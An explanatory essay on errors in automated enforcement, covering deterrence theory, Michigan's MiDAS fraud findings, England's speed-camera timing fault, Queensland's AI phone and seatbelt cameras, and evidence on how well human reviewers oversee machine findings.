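A £200 fine that reaches 40% of violators and nobody else deters anyone who would gain less than £80 from breaking the rule. If it also reaches 10% of those who comply, it deters only people who would gain less than £60, because complying now costs an average of £20 in wrongful fines. The enforcer could restore the £80 deterrent by raising the fine to about £267, but that average would then rise to £27.

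*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, credits this result to a 1986 paper by the economist Ivan Png. In Png's model, letting off one more violator in every 100 weakens deterrence exactly as much as penalising one more innocent person in every 100. Either mistake narrows the gap between q₁ and q₀, so the enforcer has to catch more violators to make up for it. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses why reducing such errors is valuable to society. Spending money on accuracy can be worthwhile even if the enforcer cares only about deterrence.

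A laboratory experiment in Milan supports the prediction that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) gave students €10 each and let them steal another €10 from a stranger, with a €10 fine for theft. When all thieves and nobody else were fined, 29.2% of students stole. When only half the thieves were fined, 81.3% stole. When all thieves and half of those who had not stolen were fined, 86.5% stole.

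In a follow-up with new students who each made a single choice, 75.0% stole when half the thieves escaped the fine, and 91.7% stole when half the innocent students were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the gap to risk aversion. An innocent student who paid the fine was left with nothing, while a thief who paid still had €10, so the wrongful fine hurt more. When they adjusted the students' starting money to remove this difference, the gap disappeared. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but its 50% error rates are far higher than would be tolerated in a working camera network.

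Png's effect is tiny when mass checking is accurate. In the 100-million-check example, without any second check, the software catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant cases. If a fine follows every finding, q₁ − q₀ is 94.9%, compared with 95% if there were no false positives. Drivers therefore have nearly as strong a reason to obey the rule, even though more than half the fines are wrong. The main objection to those fines has to be the harm they do to innocent people.

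Errors weaken deterrence much more when they repeatedly affect the same people. On George Han's street in New York, drivers got the same kind of ticket for using a legal space as for blocking the bus lane, so the tickets gave them no reason to prefer the space. Under Robodebt, people with irregular work could likewise report every dollar correctly and still receive a debt notice.

Some wrong sanctions don't affect the choice. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by Henrik Lando about mistakes of identity, in which an innocent person gets the blame for someone else's crime. If a criminal copies a car's number plate, for example, the car's owner may receive the criminal's speeding fines whether or not the owner speeds. This risk adds the same amount to q₁ and q₀, so the difference between them stays the same. Isaac Ehrlich argued that a wrongful conviction may even strengthen deterrence if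 the public believes the person was guilty. That requires the error to stay hidden, which is less likely when one fault produces thousands of identical cases.

False positives can also discourage lawful activities. A careful driver who passes the example's cameras 1,000 times a year would receive one wrongful fine on average. If the fine is £100, this works like a £100 annual tax on driving. Similarly, a factory might avoid a safe and legal process because a sensor tends to misidentify it as a banned one. Polinsky and Shavell count such discouragement as a separate cost of wrongful sanctions, in addition to weaker deterrence.

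*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models this discouragement and challenges the simple Cw/(Cw + Cm) threshold. That rule covers only what happens once a case has come up, but the standard of evidence also affects which cases come up. In Kaplow's model, demanding stronger evidence can even increase the number of wrong sanctions. For example, 1,000 firms might each be able to run a harmless project. If the risk of a wrongful sanction is 10%, perhaps only 100 go ahead, and ten of them are wrongly sanctioned. If stricter evidence cuts the risk to 5% and 600 go ahead, 30 are wrongly sanctioned, three times as many, but 500 more harmless projects take place.

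An agency that is short of money, however, will be tempted to accept weaker evidence. It can increase deterrence by catching more violators, which costs money, or by accepting weaker evidence, which costs it nothing directly. Weaker evidence usually discourages more lawful activity for the same gain in deterrence, but the agency has less reason to avoid it because most of that harm falls on other people.

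### Who decides what an error costs

The formulas need values for Cw and Cm, and people can reasonably disagree about them. The National Research Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis of lie-detector screening. It found no scientific basis for measuring staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy in the same units, and thought that elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs. The formula can still show how an enforcer implicitly weighs the two errors. An enforcer that fines people on 60% certainty is acting as if a wrong fine is at most one and a half times as bad as a missed violation, and people can ask it to defend that weighting.

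The cost of a wrong fine also varies between people. A fine that is a minor annoyance to a surgeon may leave someone on benefits unable to pay the rent, so one value of Cw cannot be right for both. The false positive rate can vary as well. An average of 0.1% might consist of 0.05% for nine-tenths of drivers and 0.55% for the remaining tenth, perhaps because the software handles their type of car badly. That tenth would receive 55% of the wrong findings, but the disparity would not be visible if the enforcer published only the average.

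Missed violations can do more harm than the formula accounts for if people trust the machine too much. The National Research Council found that officials in several US agencies tended to treat anyone who passed a lie-detector test as cleared, and warned that this could lead them to relax other precautions. Officials could place the same misplaced confidence in a factory that passes an automated check.

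The formula also adds up wrong sanctions one at a time, although they also affect people who never receive one. At one point the CIA had several hundred staff with unresolved lie-detector results. Some were effectively suspended for years, and a later commission described the effect on morale as devastating. Fear of a false result can also deter good candidates from applying. A public enforcer's wrong sanctions can make people doubt its correct ones too, and later mistakes may do more damage than earlier ones.

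Economists know much less about the size of these effects than about the algebra. In *Legal Error*, a review of the field, Schwartz (1998) judged the theory to be of limited practical use because there was so little evidence on how often legal errors occur or how they change behaviour. Automated enforcement makes it easier to measure how often errors occur, because an enforcer can record every check and have people re-examine a random sample. That sample can include cases the machine passed, unless the enforcer deletes them, as Queensland does.

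## How often automated sanctions have been wrong

An error rate for automated sanctions means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers. Michigan's unemployment fraud software is known for being wrong 93% of the time, based on a count of cases the state had reviewed. British ministers said that a fault in motorway speed cameras had affected fewer than 0.1% of activations, a count that includes readings that never led to a penalty.

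### Four ways to state the same errors

A hypothetical camera network makes 10 million checks and issues 20,000 fines, 2,000 of them wrong. The operator re-examines 1,000 fines that drivers have complained about and finds 400 mistakes. Of the 500 drivers who formally appeal, 300 win.

| Errors as a share of | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 2,000 / 10,000,000 | 0.02% |
| All fines | 2,000 / 20,000 | 10% |
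| Fines reviewed | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Fines appealed | 300 / 500 | 60% |

The operator could truthfully publish any of these figures. Wrong fines are a tiny share of all checks because almost every check involves a driver who did nothing wrong and whom the software did not flag. That share is of little use to someone who has just been fined and wants to know how likely the fine is to be a mistake. They need the share of all fines that are wrong, called the false discovery rate. The operator can only know that rate by re-examining every fine or a random sample of them.

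The error rate of Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras depends heavily on whether it is measured per flag or per assessment. Only about one in 24 of the software's flags in 2024 led to a fine. If all the others were software mistakes, the software was wrong in 96% of its flags but only 1.2% of its assessments. The true rates are probably lower, because reviewers may have rejected some real offences when the picture was unclear.

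An error rate based on reviewed cases depends on how the reviewers chose them. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the system's error rate, while a batch of complaints usually overstates it. Appeals are harder to interpret, because people who appeal tend to have good evidence and many people with a good case never try. Losing can be expensive. One driver who contested an M25 speeding charge and lost had to pay £1,118 in costs on top of a £137 fine, according to Road Safety Support's *Driver who challenged M25 speeding offence found guilty* (2023). An innocent driver without dashcam footage might sensibly pay the fine, which the operator would then record as correct.

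Operators sometimes have a reason to divide successful appeals by all fines, which gives 1.5% in the invented network but assumes that everyone who did not appeal was guilty.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system flagged 53,633 cases, and when the state reviewed more than 20,000 of them in 2016, all decided by the computer alone, it found that 93% were wrong.

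The broadcaster's headline applied the 93% to the state's fraud findings in general, but the review covered only some of them. Even if every finding outside the review was correct, the 18,600 or more wrong ones would make up about 35% of the total.

The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had played some part in. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

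In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week figures, which employers were often reluctant to do.

The other reversals had several causes. In 15%, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it already had the relevant information on file but had received it after the decision. In 5%, it had never overpaid the person, so there could be no fraud. A state hearings body had sent back the remaining 0.5% for reconsideration.

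A reversal does not always mean that the person was honest. In the averaging cases it means only that the agency had no valid evidence of dishonesty, which is reason enough to cancel a penalty. Apart from those cases, reviewers overturned about 1,900 findings, or 13% of those they had examined. The share of people in this group who had complied could therefore be well below 47.5%. It could also be higher, if some of the 7,582 findings that the agency upheld were against innocent people it failed to reach.

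Staff probably prevented some mistakes, but the drop from 93% to 47.5% is not a reliable measure of how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. For example, if staff mostly handled cases in which the claimant had replied to the agency, they would have had better evidence to work with. The agency also reviewed the groups in different years, and the second review was only half finished when it gave these figures. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings reviewed were overturned.

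If the unreviewed cases went the same way as the reviewed ones, the state would have reversed about 32,000 of some 48,000 findings, or two-thirds. These are counts of cases, and some people had more than one. The agency said it was reviewing the cases of about 40,000 people. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the system wrongly accused about that many, but the number includes people whose fraud findings the agency went on to uphold.

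Refunds are a poor measure of the harm. The agency owed money in only 13% of the cases it had overturned by May 2017. In many of the others, it owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty. It paid $722,093 in the cases where it did owe money, or about $800 per case, and had already repaid $5.4 million to other people. Carr reports that the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, losses that a refund of the penalty would not cover. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people who had waited nearly nine years. That averages roughly $6,700 per person before any legal fees.

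### The ten-second fault on England's motorways

On some English motorways, electronic signs lower the speed limit in heavy traffic and raise it when the road clears. Cameras enforce whichever limit is showing. A 2019 software upgrade introduced a delay between the signs and the cameras, and nobody in charge of the system knew about it for at least four years.

The delay was about ten seconds, according to *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* (Visavadia, 2026). Suppose a sign changes from 40 to 50 mph, and a driver speeds up to 48 and passes the camera six seconds after the change. The camera is still enforcing 40, so it records an offence. Drivers could also be caught when the limit fell, because the camera began enforcing the lower limit before they had enough time to slow down. A ten-second grace period should have protected drivers in both situations. *Camera Says Yes,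 Computer Says No!* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, traces the problem to that grace period.

The transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the fault arose from "the interaction of two systems" (Hansard, 2026). He said the camera technology goes through checks and audits. Testing the camera on its own, with a fixed limit, would probably have found nothing wrong. The limits in this case were valid but reached the cameras at the wrong moment, unlike on the A20, where the cameras enforced a limit that a court later found invalid.

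In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood, then roads minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the variable speed camera fault had occurred about 2,650 times since 2021. The affected cameras had activated about 6 million times in that period, so the error rate was about 0.04%. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, reported fewer than two errors a day in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025).

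The fault could only affect drivers who passed within seconds of a change in the limit, so dividing the errors by all 6 million activations understates how often the cameras were wrong at those times. If 10,000 of the activations happened in those few seconds, for instance, more than a quarter of them were wrong. The share of penalties that were wrong is also unclear, because police did not act on every activation.

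The 2,650 figure also covers only one known fault, so it leaves out any other mistakes the cameras made. It starts in 2021, two years after the upgrade, although the government told National Highways to continue checking back to 2019.

The fault escaped notice at individual sites, where anyone checking a camera's output would have been unlikely to spot a pattern. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) says that it affected 154 cameras. That works out at about 17 wrong activations per camera, or one every three months, among some 39,000 activations in total.

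#### One challenge and ten missed chances

The fault came to light because someone disputed a speeding offence on the M5. Lightwood mentions a single challenge, but Visavadia (2025), in *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts*, reports that several drivers fought their fines in court, some with dashcam footage that showed the limit on the sign. A driver needed evidence of both the car's speed and the limit displayed at that moment, which most drivers would not have.

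National Highways told the department about the M5 problem on 10 September 2025. Ministers learned on 13 October that it was national, and four days later the company told its supplier to stop sending the data to the police. The public did not hear about it until December. Lightwood said ministers had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, and perhaps change how people drove, before a fix was ready.

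National Highways had received its first warning in January 2025, according to a government-commissioned review by Tracey Westall. Ames (2026) quotes and summarises the review in a highly critical blog post, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*. Westall found that the company had missed ten opportunities to deal with the problem. It had made wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the fault, made little use of its own data and failed to follow its crisis procedures. She also listed "voices not heard" and a limited understanding of the technology. If the errors came at a steady rate, the cameras produced another 400 to 500 between the first warning and the October shutdown.

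Westall was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, so she was independent of the company but not of the department that oversees it. Her findings are still critical. Ames also quotes a Daily Mail report that ministers had held the review since July 2026 before publishing it in November.

#### Why 2,650 errors undid more than 36,000 cases

Police chiefs told the forces involved to cancel all cases in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Irwin Mitchell reports that more than 36,000 drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled. Drivers can take these courses instead of accepting a fine and penalty points. Forces also dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions.

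If the figure of 2,650 is right, at least 33,000 of the drivers whose courses were cancelled were not affected by the timing fault. But nobody could know which drivers were affected without comparing each case with the record of the signs. A small error rate can therefore lead to the cancellation of a very large number of sanctions when the operator cannot quickly identify the wrong ones.

The government promised to refund the wrongly penalised drivers and remove their points. Most had gone on courses, according to Visavadia, and officials said an "extremely small number" had been wrongly banned from driving. Some losses will be hard to recover. Lord Burnett pointed out in the Lords debate that penalty points raise insurance premiums, and insurers may not tell drivers by how much.

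The repair took much longer than ministers had suggested. In December 2025 they announced a solution approved by the Home Office, the interior ministry, but ten months later it was still being tested (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*). The tests then revealed a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval. According to Jervis (2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*), this made them effectively unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use them for enforcement.

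### Which tasks go wrong most

Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that faults in two fixed speed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 offences. The total is almost the same as in England, but it averages about 1,350 per camera, compared with 17 in England. A device that is wrong most of the time can therefore go unnoticed in a national total.

| System | Known errors | Divided by | Rate |
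|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings, computer alone | At least 18,600 reversed | Over 20,000 findings reviewed | 93% |
| Michigan fraud findings, some staff involvement | 6,872 reversed | 14,454 findings reviewed | 47.5% |
| New York bus-lane cameras | About 3,800 tickets | Over 530,000 tickets | 0.7% |
| English variable-limit cameras | About 2,650 activations | About 6 million activations | 0.04% |
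| Irish fixed speed cameras | Over 2,700 offences invalidated | Count only | None |
| Queensland doubled penalty points | 1,842 people | Count only | None |

The rates in the table measure slightly different things. Michigan's reviewers checked whether individual findings could be upheld. The New York and English figures count only cases affected by known faults, so they are minimums.

Even so, the different methods are unlikely to explain the whole gap in error rates between welfare fraud and speeding. The English cameras would have needed about 2.85 million wrong activations, about a thousand times the official count, to be wrong as often as Michigan's partly human decisions.

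The difference between the tasks is the more likely explanation. A speed camera measures a vehicle's speed as it passes, and the offence consists of little more than exceeding the limit. MiDAS had to work out from wage records what a person had earned in a particular week, and then whether they had lied about it. An employer's records can be wrong, a claimant can make an honest mistake, and average earnings don't show when somebody worked. Any of these problems can lead to a false accusation even if the software calculates correctly.

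Machines still fail badly at simple tasks when they have the wrong rule or the wrong background information, as on the A20. The damage from such a fault depends on how many cases share the faulty limit, map or formula and how long it takes somebody to notice, not on the average error rate of speed cameras.

These cases are weak evidence about AI. MiDAS and the English speed cameras did not fail because a learned model misjudged a picture, and the known New York errors came from a map and a calendar. The failures also became public because they were large enough to attract lawsuits, journalists or auditors, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a typical system, though they are better evidence of how systems fail.

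### The violations nobody counted

None of the rates in the table includes missed violations. Michigan's reviews covered only people the agency had accused of fraud, so they could not show how many fraudulent claims MiDAS had missed. A system that accused one guilty person and missed a thousand others would have had an error rate of zero in the same review.

Michigan wanted MiDAS partly because it had been missing violations. Carr writes that the state's auditor had found, shortly before MiDAS, that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency had also failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. With MiDAS, the state's mistakes changed from missing violations to accusing thousands of people on bad evidence, and there is no figure for how much fraud the software caught.

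Switching off a faulty machine also lets violations go unpunished. Before October 2025 the English cameras were activating more than 3,000 times a day. Police then paused enforcement that relied on their data, according to Highways News' *Thames Valley Police comment on National Highways camera issues*. If drivers behaved as before, the cameras would have activated well over a million times in the 13 months before they lost their type approval. Not all of those activations would have led to a penalty, and the police used patrols, mobile cameras and average-speed checks in the meantime. But on the 440 miles of road that the cameras covered, unpunished speeding offences almost certainly far outnumbered the wrongful penalties the fault had caused. Whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on how much worse it is to punish an innocent driver than to miss a guilty one.

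Cameras are also off for more ordinary reasons. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Road Safety Camera Commissioner (2020) found more than 60 recorded reasons for switching cameras on or off but no broad categories for downtime, so the review had to create its own, including roadworks, upgrades, vandalism, overdue tests and lost communications. If traffic is steady, a camera that detects 95% of speeding drivers while running, but runs for only 80% of the year, would detect 76% of the year's speeding drivers. An enforcer needs proper downtime records to calculate this figure.

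### The missing human comparison

A machine's error rate might be acceptable if people doing the same job make more mistakes. None of the systems in the table has a matching figure for human enforcers. Michigan's 47.5% comes closest, but it is not a human error rate, because the computer selected the cases before staff saw them.

Human mistakes are harder to count because they leave fewer records. National Highways could count the errors caused by its timing fault years later, presumably by comparing when the signs changed with when the cameras activated. If a police officer at the roadside misremembers when a sign changed, the only evidence may be the officer's and the driver's accounts. The officer also keeps no record of the speeding cars that pass while he writes a ticket. A machine can therefore look less reliable than a person simply because its errors are easier to find.

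On the other hand, a person might avoid some of the machine's worst errors. An officer who could see the sign would not have kept enforcing the old limit for ten seconds, and a caseworker who phoned the claimant might have learned in a few minutes why the wage records looked odd. Michigan's agency got new information this way in about 1,000 of the cases it reversed. But caseworkers without the software might have accused just as many honest people if they had used the same quarterly averages.

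A fair comparison would give people and the software the same randomly chosen cases, without access to each other's answers, and have a third party establish the facts. The sample would need to include cases that looked innocent, to measure missed violations too. Michigan could have run such a trial before it let MiDAS decide anything. It would have taken some staff time and a few hundred phone calls to claimants and employers.

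## What human review of machine findings achieves

Human review does not always stop a machine's mistakes. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that staff had helped make, it still overturned nearly half. Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras allow a closer look at human review because the state has published how many cases each step removes.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

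The Queensland Audit Office gives these figures for 2024:

| Step | Cases in | Cases passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Reviewers at the camera company | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 95% |
| Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 17% |

Reviewers at Acusensus, which supplies the cameras, reject about 19 of every 20 cases that the software flags. Two people at the revenue office then check each remaining case, and the office rejects about one in six. The total of 114,000 fines includes some that the office later withdrew, so the number that stood is somewhat lower.

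These reviewers clearly do not approve every case they see. The revenue office's rejections are especially strong evidence of this, because a person at Acusensus had already approved all 23,000 of those cases.

But the figures do not show how many mistakes got through, and at this volume the reviewers would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop nearly all of them. If 2.6 million of the software's flags were false alarms and one in 1,000 of those slipped past every reviewer, Queensland would have issued 2,600 wrong fines, or 2.3% of the total. If one in 100 slipped past, it would have issued 26,000, almost a quarter of the total. Anthony was wrongly fined for a phone that was in a windscreen mount, although under the procedure the auditors describe, three people would have looked at his photographs.

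The auditors mainly criticised the transport department for never carrying out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024. The department therefore did not know whether it had identified all the programme's risks, or whether human review and its other safeguards were adequate. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. It accepted the findings and promised to assess the cameras by the end of 2025.

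Error rates have been harder to obtain. Michael Berkman, a member of Queensland's state parliament, asked the transport minister how often the software was wrong in testing, how many drivers successfully contested their fines, and what "business rules" reviewers apply (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). The minister gave no figures and referred him to the Treasurer. Berkman put the same questions to the Treasurer in April (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice*, 2025). More than a year later, Brown and Raj wrote in *Harnessing AI* (2026) that there was still no public data on the system's false positives or false negatives. Researchers in China, Malaysia, Turkey and Iran have published accuracy rates of 91.9% to 98.9% for similar seatbelt cameras, so error rates can be measured.

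Brown and Raj are mainly concerned about seatbelts. The cameras use infrared light, and bright sun can wash out part of the picture. A scarf can cover the belt, or clothing can reflect infrared so similarly that the belt's edges disappear. According to Brown and Raj, a reviewer who cannot see the belt going over the passenger's shoulder treats it as worn under the arm, even when it is not visible there either. Nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly. Brown and Raj rely partly on pictures that drivers posted on social media, which are probably worse than average, and the review rules are unpublished. But if they are right about how reviewers treat hidden belts, adding reviewers would not help, because each would see the same picture and apply the same rule.

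### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers often have very little time. If Acusensus's staff spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million flags, the work would take 7,500 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. Spending a minute on each would take about 25 full-time jobs. Ten seconds may be enough to notice a phone mount, but not to work out what a shadow on somebody's lap is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting the machine's output quickly.

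They also point out that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. This could become a bigger problem as the software improves. Acusensus's reviewers currently reject most of what they see, so they have good reason to expect false alarms. If 19 in 20 flags were correct, they would see long runs of real offences and might well miss the occasional innocent driver.

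A reviewer also sees only what the machine has selected. Acusensus's staff see about one in 77 of the software's assessments, so they cannot find any offences it missed among the rest. Reviewers usually have no more evidence than the machine had. New York's reviewers approved tickets for vehicles in legal parking spaces that were missing from the system's map, presumably because nothing on their screens showed that the map was wrong.

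Disagreeing with the machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a system that advises Dutch caseworkers, who officially have the final say. One participant, from a civil society organisation, suspected that overruling Avola was difficult in practice, because caseworkers might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. A caseworker who accepted bad advice would not face this scrutiny. In traffic enforcement, an officer who approves a wrong fine may never hear about it, because many drivers pay without contesting it.

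### How often people defer to the machine

Even with enough time, reviewers may rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook problems the machine did not flag.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task much like reviewing a machine's findings. The workers saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures, and four of the last seven were wrong. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they had to apply the definition of an emissions category to find.

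Nobody in the experiment worked without AI suggestions, so the 31% may be due as much to the difficulty of the rules as to deference to the machine. But an enforcer's reviewers also have to apply difficult rules. Offering the most accurate workers a small bonus made no difference. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's made fewer corrections, which supports the worry about extra paperwork. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Workers with a more negative attitude to AI caught more of the errors.

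Professionals seem to defer to machines less, at least in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing work close to their real job.

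Human reviewers sometimes abandon a correct judgement because an AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and the AI led them to correct a mistake in another 29. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong was higher than 7%. Under time pressure the experts did not give way more often, but their errors were larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at West Point with the general public, also found fairly low rates of automation bias, 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

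People can also ignore good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which type of AI was advising them. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

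Yet people advised by the biased AI discriminated against women, while those without AI advice tended to favour them. Participants were no less likely to follow the biased AI than the fair one. So reviewers can reject much of a machine's advice and still be influenced by its bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

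### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

At the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, officials reviewed cases without knowing why a machine had picked them. Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, and the official count of victims later rose well above that. Some parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, had to repay the entire benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

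From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help decide which applications its staff would check by hand. The applications it scored highest went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

The accusations began years before the authority introduced the model, and harsh repayment rules did much of the damage, so the 26,000 is not a count of the model's mistakes. But the case shows how little a reviewer can do about a biased selection. An official who does not know that nationality raised the score cannot object to it. The official can only search the file for something wrong, which a long application often contains.

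Suppose 20% of applications have a paperwork error, regardless of the parents' nationality. The model sends officials 10% of the applications from Dutch parents and 30% of those from foreign parents. If the officials find every error in these applications and treat everyone alike, they will penalise 2% of the Dutch parents and 6% of the foreign parents. Each finding would be correct, but foreign parents would still be three times as likely to face a penalty. If the authority then used those findings to train the next model, foreign parents would look like a greater risk.

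### Whether requiring review makes bad systems look safe

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, argued in 2022 that laws requiring people to oversee government algorithms have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Second, the laws make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person may also be blamed for failures instead of whoever chose the system. Gaube and colleagues share the concern that oversight can create "an illusion of control" and turn overseers into scapegoats.

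Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed. Queensland would have trouble meeting that standard, because it relies on human review as a safeguard but has published no evidence of how many wrong fines the reviewers stop or let through.

The usual reply is that review works if reviewers have independent evidence, enough time and the power to overrule the machine. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that reviewers need relevant information, the ability to recognise a problem in it, and the authority and a practical way to intervene.

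*Better Together?* (2025) provides some good evidence from a field experiment with 4,681 cases in US child protection. Teams deciding which reported families to investigate had their usual information, and for a random set of families they could also consult an algorithm, which they were free to disagree with. With the algorithm, gaps in harm between children of different races, sexes and income groups fell by half. Because the comparison was with decisions made without the algorithm, the experiment shows that a tool can help people decide. It is weaker evidence on whether people can make up for the faults of a bad tool.

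*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores meaning fairer lists. An AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 they achieved by searching manually, so they corrected much of the AI's bias but not all of it.

Green's critics are probably right that human review can work, but this does little to justify a law that simply requires a human reviewer. Such a law treats a Dutch official who is given an unexplained risk score the same as a caseworker who can phone the claimant and cancel the accusation. The agency still has to show which kind of reviewer it has.

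### How to test the reviewers

To assess human review, an enforcer can start by counting how often reviewers overrule the machine. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses this count to judge whether reviewers exercise oversight in practice. If they never reject a finding, either the machine is almost always right or they aren't properly checking its findings.

A healthy override rate is only weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 findings and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random removes about 10 wrong findings and 90 correct ones, leaving about 90 innocent people facing a penalty. A careful reviewer who rejects 90 wrong findings and 10 correct ones leaves 10. Both have an override rate of 10%. Queensland's 17% rate is likewise consistent with either kind of review.

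An enforcer can test its reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their normal workload and counting how many they get right. Airport security similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 69% and 81%. The enforcer should plant real violations too, because a reviewer who rejected every machine finding would catch all the planted mistakes.

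The planted mistakes also have to resemble the ones the machine makes. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study would have looked competent if the test had contained only misspelt figures. Fines that drivers have overturned, such as those for phones in windscreen mounts, would be a good source of such mistakes. The enforcer must remove the planted cases before anyone receives a fine.

In a blind second reading, another person judges the same evidence without knowing the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its answer. The second reviewer's sample should include images that the software passed, because otherwise the reviewer knows that every image was flagged. Queensland would have to keep some of those passed images instead of deleting them. The transport department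 already checks every week that the software's results agree with human assessments, but this is a blind test only if the people making those assessments do not know the software's results.

Blind readers can still make the same mistake. If two of them follow a rule that a belt they can't see must be under the arm, they will agree on every washed-out photograph, whether or not the rule is right. To test the rule, Queensland would need photographs of people whose belts it had checked in person. It could pay a few hundred volunteers of different builds to ride past the cameras at midday, some with the belt under the arm and some with it over the shoulder, and record which of them would be fined.

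## Notice, evidence and appeal

Due process is the notice, reasons, evidence, hearing and appeal that an enforcer owes someone it is about to penalise. It lets that person supply facts that the machine and its reviewer often lack, such as who was driving or when a job ended. It also costs money, and automated penalties are cheap partly because enforcers give a hearing only to people who ask for one.

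### How much procedure a penalty needs

American courts decide how much procedure is enough using a test from a dispute over disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the agency that monitored his health wrote that it thought he had recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He wrote back disputing one detail, and his payments stopped. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before he lost the money.

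In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it from them wrongly, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

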